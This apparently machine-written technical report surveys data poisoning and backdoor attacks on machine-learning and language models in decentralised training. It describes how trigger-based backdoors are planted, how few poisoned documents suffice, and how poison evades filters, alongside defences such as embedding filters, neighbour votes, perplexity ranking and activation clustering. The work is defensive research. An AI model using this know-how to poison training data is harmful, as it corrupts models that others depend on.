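# Detecting poisoned training data in decentralised AI with text embeddings, model activations and provenance records

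## Poisoned training data and why decentralised training is exposed to it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves. The attacker need not change any code or access the machine that does the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists some real-world cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its conversations with users. A group of extremists tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Security researchers call the work of finding and removing poisoned examples data sanitisation.

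### The main forms of poisoning

Label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, gives honest examples the wrong class label. For instance, an attacker might mark a few hundred advertisements for one product as "not spam" in a spam filter's training set, and the filter then learns to let that product's advertisements through.

An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. If the attacker randomly relabels spam as legitimate and legitimate messages as spam, the filter makes so many mistakes that people stop using it. Cinà and colleagues classify this as "indiscriminate" poisoning, as opposed to attacks on a few chosen inputs.

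A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data, and the trigger is the input feature that sets it off. In a small demonstration for *SoK*, a survey of decentralised AI, Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) added a 3×3-pixel patch to a few training images of clothing so that the model would learn to classify anything with the patch as a sneaker. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned and no defence in place, the attack worked on 98.4% of patched test images. The model still classified 91.7% of ordinary images correctly, so testing it only on those would have given little reason to suspect a backdoor.

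Clean-label poison is harder to spot by eye because the label is right. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives a working definition for categorising the papers it reviews, which requires clean-label poisoned data to pass a human inspection of the label.

*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works even though the poisoned data is correctly labelled. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of a cat for a dog. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled photographs of dogs so that they surround the cat photograph in the model's internal representation of images. The trained model then tends to put the cat in the same class as its neighbours. The attacker does not need access to the victim's model, and can work out the alterations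 on substitute models that probably resemble it.

For language models, which learn from running text without class labels, the nearest counterpart is a poisoned document that reads like an ordinary one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, wrote poisoned documents in the form of changelogs, forum answers and commit messages (programmers' short notes on a code change). Each document mentions, as if it were routine, that a certain string of text calls for a certain command.

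These categories overlap. Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are ways to make a poisoned example, while availability attacks and backdoors are possible goals of an attack. An attacker can use either method to plant a backdoor.

### Who can see the raw examples

A company that trains on data in its own storage can at least inspect it. In decentralised AI, several parties supply the data or the computing, and often none of them can inspect all the data. How serious this is depends on the arrangement.

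In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners keep their data and train a copy of the model on it themselves. They send only the resulting model updates to a central server, which combines them. Some versions do without the server, and participants exchange parameters with their neighbours instead. Lui and colleagues write one round of this serverless training in two steps. Participant $i$ has model parameters $\theta_i$ and private data $D_i$, and first takes a training step on that data:

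$$\theta_i^{(k+1/2)} = \theta_i^{(k)} - \eta \nabla L_i(\theta_i^{(k)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss (the model's error) on $D_i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The participant then takes a weighted average of what its neighbours computed, with weights $W_{ij}$:

$$\theta_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, \theta_j^{(k+1/2)}$$

Participant $i$'s data affect what it shares only through the gradient $\nabla L_i$, which averages over all of its examples. Neighbours receive the result as a long list of numbers, without the examples, so each participant can inspect only its own data.

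With pooled data, by contrast, many people contribute to a common stock and somebody else trains on it. Vana and Ocean are two such networks, both built on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that no single party can secretly rewrite. Contributors earn fees for their datasets. Ocean encrypts the data and gives access only to authorised parties. Vana uses validators, participants who score the quality of contributions, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to verify something about data without disclosing them. Buyers can read the raw examples in datasets they have paid to access, but other contributors generally cannot, and what validators can read depends on the design.

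An open training network goes further and lets anyone join, often under a pseudonym and for payment. Bittensor and FLock.io are the best-known examples in Lui and colleagues' survey. Participants train models and submit the results, validators score the submissions, and the network pays out according to the scores. On FLock.io, whoever sets the task gives the validators evaluation data. In the survey's general model of these networks, participants keep their training examples, so validators judge a model by how well it does on the evaluation data. A good score doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model also does well on ordinary data.

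All three arrangements lack a curator with both the authority and the access to throw out bad data. Paying contributors makes this worse because it attracts people who want the reward for as little honest work as possible. In an open network, one person may also appear under many false identities. Lui and colleagues cite work on federated learning in which a single compromised participant was enough to plant a reliable backdoor. They also caution against relying heavily on the blockchain, because a permanent ledger helps with later auditing but keeps poisoned contributions as well as honest ones.

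### Three kinds of check

An embedding check compares examples by their vectors, the lists of numbers that an encoder assigns to them. The usual encoder for text is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so a defender can look for examples that lie far from the rest of their class or among examples with a different label.

An activation check examines the internal values that a model produces while it processes an example. In the clothing demonstration, the model would recognise a real sneaker by its shape and a poisoned example by its patch. It would label both "sneaker", but the internal values may differ, and the check is meant to detect that difference.

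The remaining kind of check uses provenance records, which are metadata on who or what produced a piece of data, when, and how it changed afterwards. A defender can use them to group all examples from one device or account into a segment, then accept or reject the whole segment.

*Data Poisoning*, a page of an online guide to decentralised AI, lists "BERT embedding, activations analysis and provenance information analysis" in a single sentence as aids to early detection. It does not give a procedure for any of the three or evidence that they work, so the evidence has to come from the research papers behind each method. In 2021, Whang and colleagues reviewed data sanitisation for tabular and image data and concluded from a study of several defences that none could adequately withstand a carefully designed attack. Most sanitisation looks for outliers, and a competent attacker makes poisoned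 data that is not an outlier. The review is now five years old and predates much of the work on large language models, but the difficulty it describes remains.

BERT is a neural network and its embeddings are internal values too, so this report distinguishes embedding checks from activation checks by whether the network was trained on the suspect data. An encoder that never trained on those data has not learned the attacker's backdoor. Its embeddings can show that a text is odd or that its label does not fit, but they cannot identify a harmless-looking trigger. A model trained on the suspect data may have learned the backdoor, and its activations can then carry traces of it. Fine-tuning BERT on the suspect data (continuing its training on them) and then examining its vectors therefore counts as an activation check.

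This difference also determines when each check can run. An embedding check can run before any training, as soon as the defender has the text. The usual activation check requires a trial training run. The defender trains a model on all the data, examines the activations, removes the examples that look suspect and trains again. Provenance records are useful both before training and after a trial run. A defender can verify a signature before training, but needs trial runs with and without a segment to find out whether it does damage. An older test, Reject on Negative Impact, does much the same for single examples. In federated learning, the data is never collected in one place, so the participants must run the checks on their own devices, or the server must examine the updates in each training round.

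### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make large models fairly safe, since 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could place. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double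 the usual amount of text. They repeated every configuration three times, which made 72 models in all.

The researchers used a crude backdoor, which was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

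The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, more than 20 times as much, for the smallest model. The larger model was still no harder to poison, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion.

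Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. In one test, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Activation checks are harder to use because a model may not learn a backdoor until well into training. In Anthropic's account of the experiment, the charts for 250 poisoned documents show almost no effect during the first part of training. The backdoor appeared about 45% of the way through for the 2-billion-parameter model, at 55 to 60% for the two largest and at around 75% for the smallest, after the models had seen between 100 and 200 poisoned documents. A trial run on a random tenth of the data would save money, but it would include only about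 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, probably too few for the model to learn the backdoor that the check is supposed to find.

These results support only limited conclusions. Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert bad code. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al.) offers some indirect evidence, which suggests that size alone is not much protection. Across 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of harmful data more quickly.

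It is less clear whether a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues tested this only under simplified conditions, using a different backdoor that switched the model's language. Further training on correct behaviour reduced the attack's success rate to near zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

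Hu and colleagues got the opposite result in October 2026. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, ran the later training stages on clean data, and found that the backdoor survived, more strongly in larger models. With a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, the largest model carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. They also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' 2025 experiment. Some effect remained at a rate of 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, though this comes from single training runs. Persistence seems to depend on the backdoor, the trigger and the stage at which the poison enters, so a defender cannot count on later training to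 remove a backdoor.

Anthropic gives two reasons why its result should help defenders more than attackers, but neither carries over well to decentralised training. The first is that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen material into the training set, rather than producing enough of it. A network that accepts contributions from anyone largely removes that difficulty. The second is that the attacker has to act first, so the defender can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. This assumes that the defender has the dataset, which may not be true in decentralised training.

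### What a check has to achieve when poison is rare

Three measures describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the check flags.

If 250 items in a dataset of 1,000,000 are poisoned, a check with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 240 of the poisoned items and about 9,998 of the 999,750 clean ones.

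| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 240 | 10 | 250 |
| Clean | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,238 | 989,762 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 240 divided by 10,238, or about 2.3%, so roughly 42 of every 43 flagged items are clean. Perfect recall, with all 250 poisoned items caught, would raise precision to only 2.4%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 71%, because the check would then flag only about 100 clean items.

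Suppose an experimenter poisons 10% of a dataset and applies the same check. It now flags 96,000 poisoned items and 9,000 clean ones, a precision of 91%. Precision is higher than before only because the dataset contains more poison. A published precision figure therefore means little without the share of poison in the test data. Recall and the false positive rate carry over somewhat better to datasets with a different share of poison, provided the check does not depend on poison being common.

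A check with low precision can still be useful. A defender who deletes everything it flags loses about 1% of the data and leaves 10 poisoned items in place. That is far below the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, although a different backdoor might need fewer. The attacker can respond by sending more poisoned items, and if they send 2,500, the same check would leave 100. Deletion is also harder to justify in a network that pays its contributors or bans them for poisoning, because the people who submitted the 9,998 clean items it flags could lose pay or be banned despite doing nothing wrong.

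## Checking examples by their text embeddings

The outcome of an embedding check depends on the choice of encoder and on the rule for which vectors count as out of place.

### How BERT turns a text into a vector

BERT splits a text into tokens and puts a special token called CLS (short for "classification") in front of them. Each token starts with a vector that reflects only the token itself and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (24 in the large version of BERT). Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, using weights calculated from the vectors themselves. The word "charge" therefore ends up with one vector in a sentence about a phone battery and a different one in a sentence about a court case. Google trained the network mainly by hiding words in ordinary text and having it predict them from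 the words on either side.

The last layer produces one vector per token, but the check needs one per text. The defender can take the CLS vector, which has picked up information from all the other tokens on its way through the layers. Alternatively, the defender can average the token vectors:

$$x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the last-layer vector of token $t$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. With the large version of BERT, both methods give a vector of 1,024 numbers.

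BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the defender has to cut a longer document into pieces or leave the end unchecked. Averaging also dilutes short insertions. If an attacker adds a one-word trigger to a 200-word review, only about one in 200 of the averaged vectors is new. The vectors of the surrounding words also change a little, but the review's embedding usually stays close to the original.

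There are two common ways to compare the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two texts. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

$$\|u-v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j}(u_j-v_j)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and measures only whether they point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

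If the defender scales all embedding vectors to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same nearest neighbours.

### Two filters that need no knowledge of the attack

The simplest filter measures how far each example lies from the centre of its class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, include it among five common filters. If $x_i$ is the vector of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label, the centre of class $y$ is the average over the $n_y$ examples with that label, and an example's score is its distance from the centre of its own class:

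$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} x_i \qquad\qquad s_i = \|x_i-\mu_{y_i}\|_2$$

The defender then discards the highest-scoring examples in each class, say the top 5%. This removes 5% of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. In a dataset of 1,000,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, the filter would discard 50,000, so its precision could not exceed 0.5%.

Another filter compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ examples closest to example $i$. The filter takes the most common label among them and flags the example if its own label is different:

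$$\hat{y}_i = \operatorname{mode}\{\,y_j : j \in N_k(i)\,\} \qquad\qquad \text{flag } i \text{ if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i$$

This needs no cut-off score, and on well-separated clean data it flags very little. The defender only has to choose $k$.

Suppose an encoder produced two numbers per text, and a dataset contained eight honest film reviews. The four negative ones lie at (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 4), and the four positive ones at (7, 2), (8, 1), (8, 3) and (9, 2). An attacker submits a ninth review that complains about the film but is labelled "positive". Since the encoder reads only the text, it places this review at (2, 2), among the negative reviews. The centre of the reviews labelled positive moves from (8, 2) to (6.8, 2).

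| Review labelled "positive" | Distance from class centre | Labels of its 3 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped review at (2, 2) | 4.8 | 3 negative |
| Honest review at (7, 2) | 0.2 | 3 positive |
| Honest review at (8, 1) | 1.6 | 3 positive |
| Honest review at (8, 3) | 1.6 | 3 positive |
| Honest review at (9, 2) | 2.2 | 3 positive |

Both filters flag only the flipped review. The honest negative reviews also pass, because each has two other honest negative reviews and the flipped review as its three neighbours.

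Koh and colleagues also describe a nearest-neighbour filter that ignores labels and flags examples far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour. It would miss the flipped review here, because the review's text is ordinary and only its label is wrong. The review's third-nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1, the smallest such distance in the dataset, so by this measure it is the least suspicious review.

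If the attacker submits four copies of the flipped review instead of one, the centre of the positive class moves to (5, 2), which is 3 away from the copies and 4 away from the honest review at (9, 2). The centre filter would discard that honest review first. The neighbour vote fails too, because each copy's three nearest neighbours are the other copies, all labelled "positive". Raising $k$ to 7 adds the four honest negative reviews to each copy's neighbours, where they outvote the other three copies, so the filter flags the poison. But each honest negative review now has four copies and only three honest reviews among its own neighbours, so the filter also flags all four honest negative reviews.

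The same thing can happen in much larger, real datasets wherever poison is locally as common as honest data. For example, the attacker who marks a few hundred advertisements for one product as "not spam" adds examples that resemble one another. For small values of $k$, these advertisements are one another's neighbours, so they pass the vote. To be sure of outvoting 300 of them, the defender would need a $k$ of about 600 and enough similar, correctly labelled advertisements nearby.

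The neighbour vote should do better against a backdoor whose examples carry the wrong label. In the clothing demonstration from the previous section, a shirt with a small patch was labelled "sneaker". An encoder that had never trained on that data would probably still place the picture among the shirts, where its label would differ from its neighbours' labels. The vote could then catch the wrong label even if nobody had noticed the patch.

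People who clean up accidental labelling mistakes use the same idea. *LEMoN* (2024) lists several earlier methods that take a vote among an example's neighbours in an embedding space or measure how mixed their labels are. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) applies a variant to text. The experimenters deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of sentence pairs, where the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from the other. They then ran BERT on separate validation examples, found the training example nearest to each, and marked it as suspect if its label differed from BERT's prediction. With this method, the defender inspects only the training examples nearest to validation examples.

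### Measured results for the two filters

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested both filters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and aeroplanes. They took their embeddings from the second-to-last layer of a network trained only on clean images, so the encoder had not trained on the poison. However, it handled images instead of text.

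The attacker used clean-label poison, like the altered dog photographs described earlier. A poisoned frog image still looked like a frog and was correctly labelled, but its vector in the network was close to those of aeroplane images, so the neighbour vote could flag it.

The researchers tried two attacks. Feature collision moves every poisoned image towards the target, the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Convex polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images.

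| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Feature collision: clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Convex polytope: clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

After the neighbour vote, neither attack succeeded even once. The centre filter missed half of the poison in the first attack. In the second, it caught nearly all of the poison but discarded about twice as many clean images as the vote did.

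The totals in the table combine many separate runs. Each convex polytope run had five poisoned images in a training set of 500 (1%). A filter that removes all five along with 4.3% of the 495 clean images discards about 26 images, a precision of roughly 19%. That is acceptable when the images come from a public dataset, but less so when each one belongs to a contributor who expects payment.

If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority of any image's $k$ nearest neighbours. A defender does not know how many images are poisoned, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ at one to two times the number of examples in the largest class. In their tests, values far above that removed so many clean images that the model's accuracy fell sharply.

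This rule depends on classes being similar in size. If the target belongs to a small class, that class may have too few honest examples to outvote the poison around the target. In the researchers' tests, the defence became less reliable once the target class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the others. Duplicating the small class's examples before the vote restored nearly perfect results. Data from volunteers or paid contributors is rarely balanced, so a defender would probably need this step.

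The results look worse with more poison and stronger attacks. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, retested the neighbour vote on CIFAR-10 with poison equal to 14% of the training set. They counted only attacks that always succeeded without a defence. With the vote in place, the average success rate across four network architectures was 8% for feature collision, 48% for gradient matching (a newer attack) and 66% for bullseye polytope (a refinement of convex polytope). On one architecture, bullseye polytope succeeded 99% of the time. The researchers found that the vote generally worked when there was little poison but quickly failed as the amount grew.

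De Gaspari and colleagues propose a different version of the centre check. They take a pretrained network and freeze it, which means that its parameters stay fixed while a small classifier trains on top. Instead of using only the last layer, they record the average and the variance of the values at many depths in the network. Together, these figures form a "characteristic vector" $\mathcal{X}_j$ for each image $j$ and a centre $\mathcal{C}_y$ for each class $y$. The check finds the closest centre and compares it with the image's label:

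$$y_j^{r} = \arg\min_{y}\, d(\mathcal{X}_j, \mathcal{C}_y) \qquad\qquad \text{remove } j \text{ if } y_j^{r} \neq y_j$$

The distance $d$ is the sum of the cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity) across all the layers. Whereas the ordinary centre filter tests whether an image is far from its own class, this one tests whether it is closer to another class, since the attacker has to move it there for the attack to work. It also has no fixed quota of examples to discard.

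The check cut the success rate to 3% for feature collision and 4% for each of the other two attacks. The classifier's accuracy was 89.6%, practically the same as with clean data. The results were similar when the frozen network had been trained on a different but related set of images.

The attackers in these experiments knew which frozen network the defender used, but all three attacks were older than the check and none was designed to evade it. The method also relies on averages and variances from batch-normalisation layers, which are common in image networks but absent from BERT, so someone would have to adapt it to text and test it again.

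Recall can also be a misleading measure. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) made 500 poisoned images with the gradient matching attack and looked for the smallest group that was enough for it to succeed. When they trained a network from scratch, that group was only 8% of the total, or about 40 images. A filter that removed the other 460 would have a recall of 92% and leave the attack intact, while a filter with poor recall might stop the attack if it happened to remove those 40. De Gaspari and colleagues similarly report that the poisoned images whose vectors overlapped with those of clean images had no effect on the model. Recall is more informative when a new network is trained only on top of frozen features, because about 90% of the poisoned images in the experiment by Yang and colleagues were effective in that setting.

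Koh and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who accounts for such filters can design poisoned data that passes several common types at once and still does serious damage.

### Searching for poison when the trigger is known

Sometimes a defender does know something about the attack. Users may notice that a sentiment classifier rates every comment about a certain film as positive, even harsh ones. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested whether a defender in this position can find the training examples responsible.

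The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training data included 50 poisoned examples meant to make the model classify any sentence containing a chosen trigger phrase as positive. The researchers ran the experiment with three triggers: the title of a James Bond film, the name of a research conference and the phrase "this talentless actor". None of the poisoned examples contained any part of the trigger phrase, so searching the dataset for the phrase would not have found them.

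When the trigger was the Bond title, the poisoned model classified 49% of negative test sentences containing it as positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8% to 94.7%, a drop too small to notice.

The full training set had 67,439 examples, but most were fragments of longer sentences. Without the fragments, the defender had 6,970 examples to inspect, and 50 of them (0.7%) were poisoned. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which examples to inspect first.

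The first ranking used embeddings. The researchers collected the test sentences that contained the trigger and that the model had misclassified. They then computed the CLS vector of every training example and measured its Euclidean distance to the nearest of those sentences:

$$s_i = \min_{t \in T} \|h_i - h_t\|_2$$

Here $h_i$ is the CLS vector of training example $i$, and $T$ is the set of misclassified sentences that contain the trigger. The defender inspects the examples with the smallest distances first. If a training example caused the model to associate the trigger with the positive label, its vector may lie close to the vectors of the misclassified sentences.

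The other ranking used perplexity, the measure of unpredictability mentioned earlier. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, a language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of those probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Garbled text has a higher perplexity than fluent, predictable prose. The poisoned examples often contained phrases that were not fluent English, so the researchers measured the perplexity of every training example with the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and inspected the highest-scoring examples first. They could rank the examples this way without knowing the trigger.

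The paper gives one result for each ranking, averaged over the three triggers. The recall and precision figures below follow from its counts.

| | Distance to trigger sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Examples inspected | 1,555 (22%) | 622 (9%) |
| Poisoned examples found | 42 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Recall | 84% | 36% |
| Precision | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Poisoned examples expected from a random inspection of the same size | 11 | 4 or 5 |

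Both rankings find about four times as much poison as random inspection. Their precision is nearly the same, but they stop at different depths, so we can't tell from the table alone which is better. Wallace and colleagues plotted both in full and found that distance was more effective for a large part of the poison. Some poisoned examples still ranked so low that the defender would have to inspect up to half the training data to find them.

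At 30 seconds per example, a person would need about 13 hours to inspect the 1,555 sentences above the cut-off, and would still miss eight poisoned examples. At the same proportion, a dataset of 1,000,000 examples would require about 223,000 inspections. Deleting everything above the cut-off without inspecting it would save that time but would also remove 22% of the honest examples (1,513).

Perplexity did poorly partly because clean film reviews can also be hard to predict. The paper quotes "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites" as a clean sentence with a high score. How well perplexity detects other poison depends on how unusual the text is. The documents in the 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues contained hundreds of random tokens and would stand out. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs as changelogs and forum answers that were meant to look routine, so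 they would probably receive ordinary scores.

The researchers also tried ending the training early. The attack became effective more slowly than the model's ordinary accuracy improved, so stopping early weakened the backdoor but left the model somewhat less accurate. Stopping early doesn't identify any poisoned examples, and a defender who is unaware of the attack can't tell when to stop.

The distance ranking, sometimes cited as evidence that BERT embeddings can reveal poison, requires the defender to know the trigger and have access to the whole training set. Without the trigger, the defender has no misclassified trigger sentences to measure from. The method is therefore useful for investigating an attack after somebody has noticed its effects, but of little use for screening new contributions. An investigator in a federated network would not have access to the whole training set.

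The other condition is that the vectors came from a RoBERTa model that had trained on the poison. Wallace and colleagues compared this model with a RoBERTa model trained without the poison by plotting each model's CLS vectors for 700 ordinary training examples, 10 poisoned ones and 20 test sentences with the Bond trigger. In the unpoisoned model, many of the poisoned examples lay farther from the trigger sentences than ordinary examples did. A defender who had used that model for the ranking would have inspected many ordinary examples before reaching those poisoned ones. Some of the poisoned examples moved close to the trigger sentences only after the model trained on the poison.

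The ranking therefore counts as an activation check, like methods that cluster a trained model's internal values without knowing the trigger.

### Tests with newer encoders

Many of the encoders that defenders can use today are adapted from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 340 million for the large version of BERT. They can process thousands of tokens at once and produce vectors of up to 4,096 numbers. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) measured how much these larger encoders help in finding unusual texts.

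They built the test from existing text collections. In each collection, they labelled some texts normal and others unusual, then trained ten detectors on the normal texts alone. The detectors included distance to the nearest neighbours and several neural networks. Each detector then scored a mixture of new normal and unusual texts. The researchers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The table shows the average AUROC over the ten detectors for BERT with averaged token vectors and for the best of the 30 newer embeddings.

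| Normal texts | Unusual texts | BERT | Best newer embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries of one category | Entries of four other categories | 86% | 98% |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam messages | 52% | 91% |
| Emails from two frequent senders | Emails from people who sent only one | 60% | 90% |
| Positive sentences from film reviews | Negative sentences | 54% | 72% |
| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 45% | 56% |

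The newer encoders did better in every row, with a very large improvement for spam. The more elaborate detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance, so the gain came from the embeddings.

The bottom two rows matter most for label flipping, because the detectors there had to find negative reviews labelled "positive". On full-length reviews, even the best embedding was only slightly better than guessing. An encoder places texts on the same subject close together, and positive and negative reviews of a film share most of their subject matter. The two kinds of review formed separate groups in the worked example, but real embeddings may not separate them nearly as well. The neighbour vote has an advantage here because it uses the labels of both classes, but Xiao and Fan did not test it.

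The figures are also optimistic for a defender who wants to find poison. The detectors learned from a large, trusted set of normal texts, but someone who screens contributions usually has only an unlabelled mixture of normal and poisoned texts. The best embedding also differed between collections, and a poor choice could undo most of the gain. On the text messages, one of OpenAI's newer encoders reached only 58%. The unusual texts were ordinary spam, emails and reviews that nobody had written to get past a filter.

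Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 deliberately poisoned examples into 5,040 honest mathematics questions and answers of the kind that contributors might submit for fine-tuning. The poison was meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions, but it read like harmless, relevant training data. These questions and answers have no class labels to compare, so the neighbour vote does not apply and the defender can only look for unusual texts.

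The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, which matched the true share of poison. A real defender would not know that share. Simplified Isolation Kernel, a 2025 method that works on text embeddings, found no poison when it examined the questions alone or the questions with their answers. On the answers alone, its recall and precision were both 2%, about the same as flagging examples at random. Context Vector Data Description, a 2019 method that learns several typical contexts from normal text, did best. It found 39% of the poison with a precision of 37% on the answers alone, but found none on the questions alone.

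A test on pictures with captions gave a similar result. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes poisoned training examples in which the text differs from a clean version by one common word and the picture by a small local edit. CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in the same vector space, gave the poisoned examples and their clean counterparts almost identical scores for closeness to the concept that the attacker wanted to insert.

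The newer encoders are much better than BERT at finding off-topic texts, spam and other material that differs from the rest of the data, so a defender who still uses BERT for this has good reason to switch. However, these tests provide no evidence that the newer encoders are better at finding poison that resembles the clean data around it.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image and text data that uses several features instead of a single score. It ranks the examples by each feature before any training on them, and removes those on which the rankings agree. The extent of the agreement also determines how many examples to remove, so the defender does not have to guess the share of poison in advance, which the centre filter requires. An attacker would have to make the poison look ordinary by several measures at once. This is harder than passing one filter, though Koh and colleagues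 managed it against the filters of 2018.

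## Clustering a trained model's activations

Unlike the distance ranking that Wallace and colleagues tested, activation clustering does not require the defender to know the trigger. It also needs no trusted set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented it as the first method to find backdoor poison and repair the model without verified data. Chen and colleagues released it in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

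As in the clothing demonstration, a network can give two examples the same label for different reasons. If an attacker applies the label "speed limit" to pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, the trained network puts these pictures in the same class as real speed limit signs, but the two groups should produce different values in the last hidden layer, the final step before the output. When Chen and colleagues plotted these values for three poisoned classes, each formed two distinct clouds of points, while an unpoisoned class showed no such division.

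### From the training run to two clusters

The defender trains a network on all the data, including the poison, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer as one vector per example. On handwritten digits, the researchers detected poison better with the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers added. They suggest that early layers respond to simple features that have little to do with the poison and mostly add noise.

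Next, the defender sorts the vectors by class label and works on one class at a time. Otherwise the clusters would mostly reflect differences between classes.

The vectors can be very long, and in so many dimensions, near and far points become hard to tell apart by distance. The defender therefore shortens the vectors with independent component analysis, which looks for a few directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. Chen and colleagues kept ten components and got about the same results with six or fourteen. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, worked less well.

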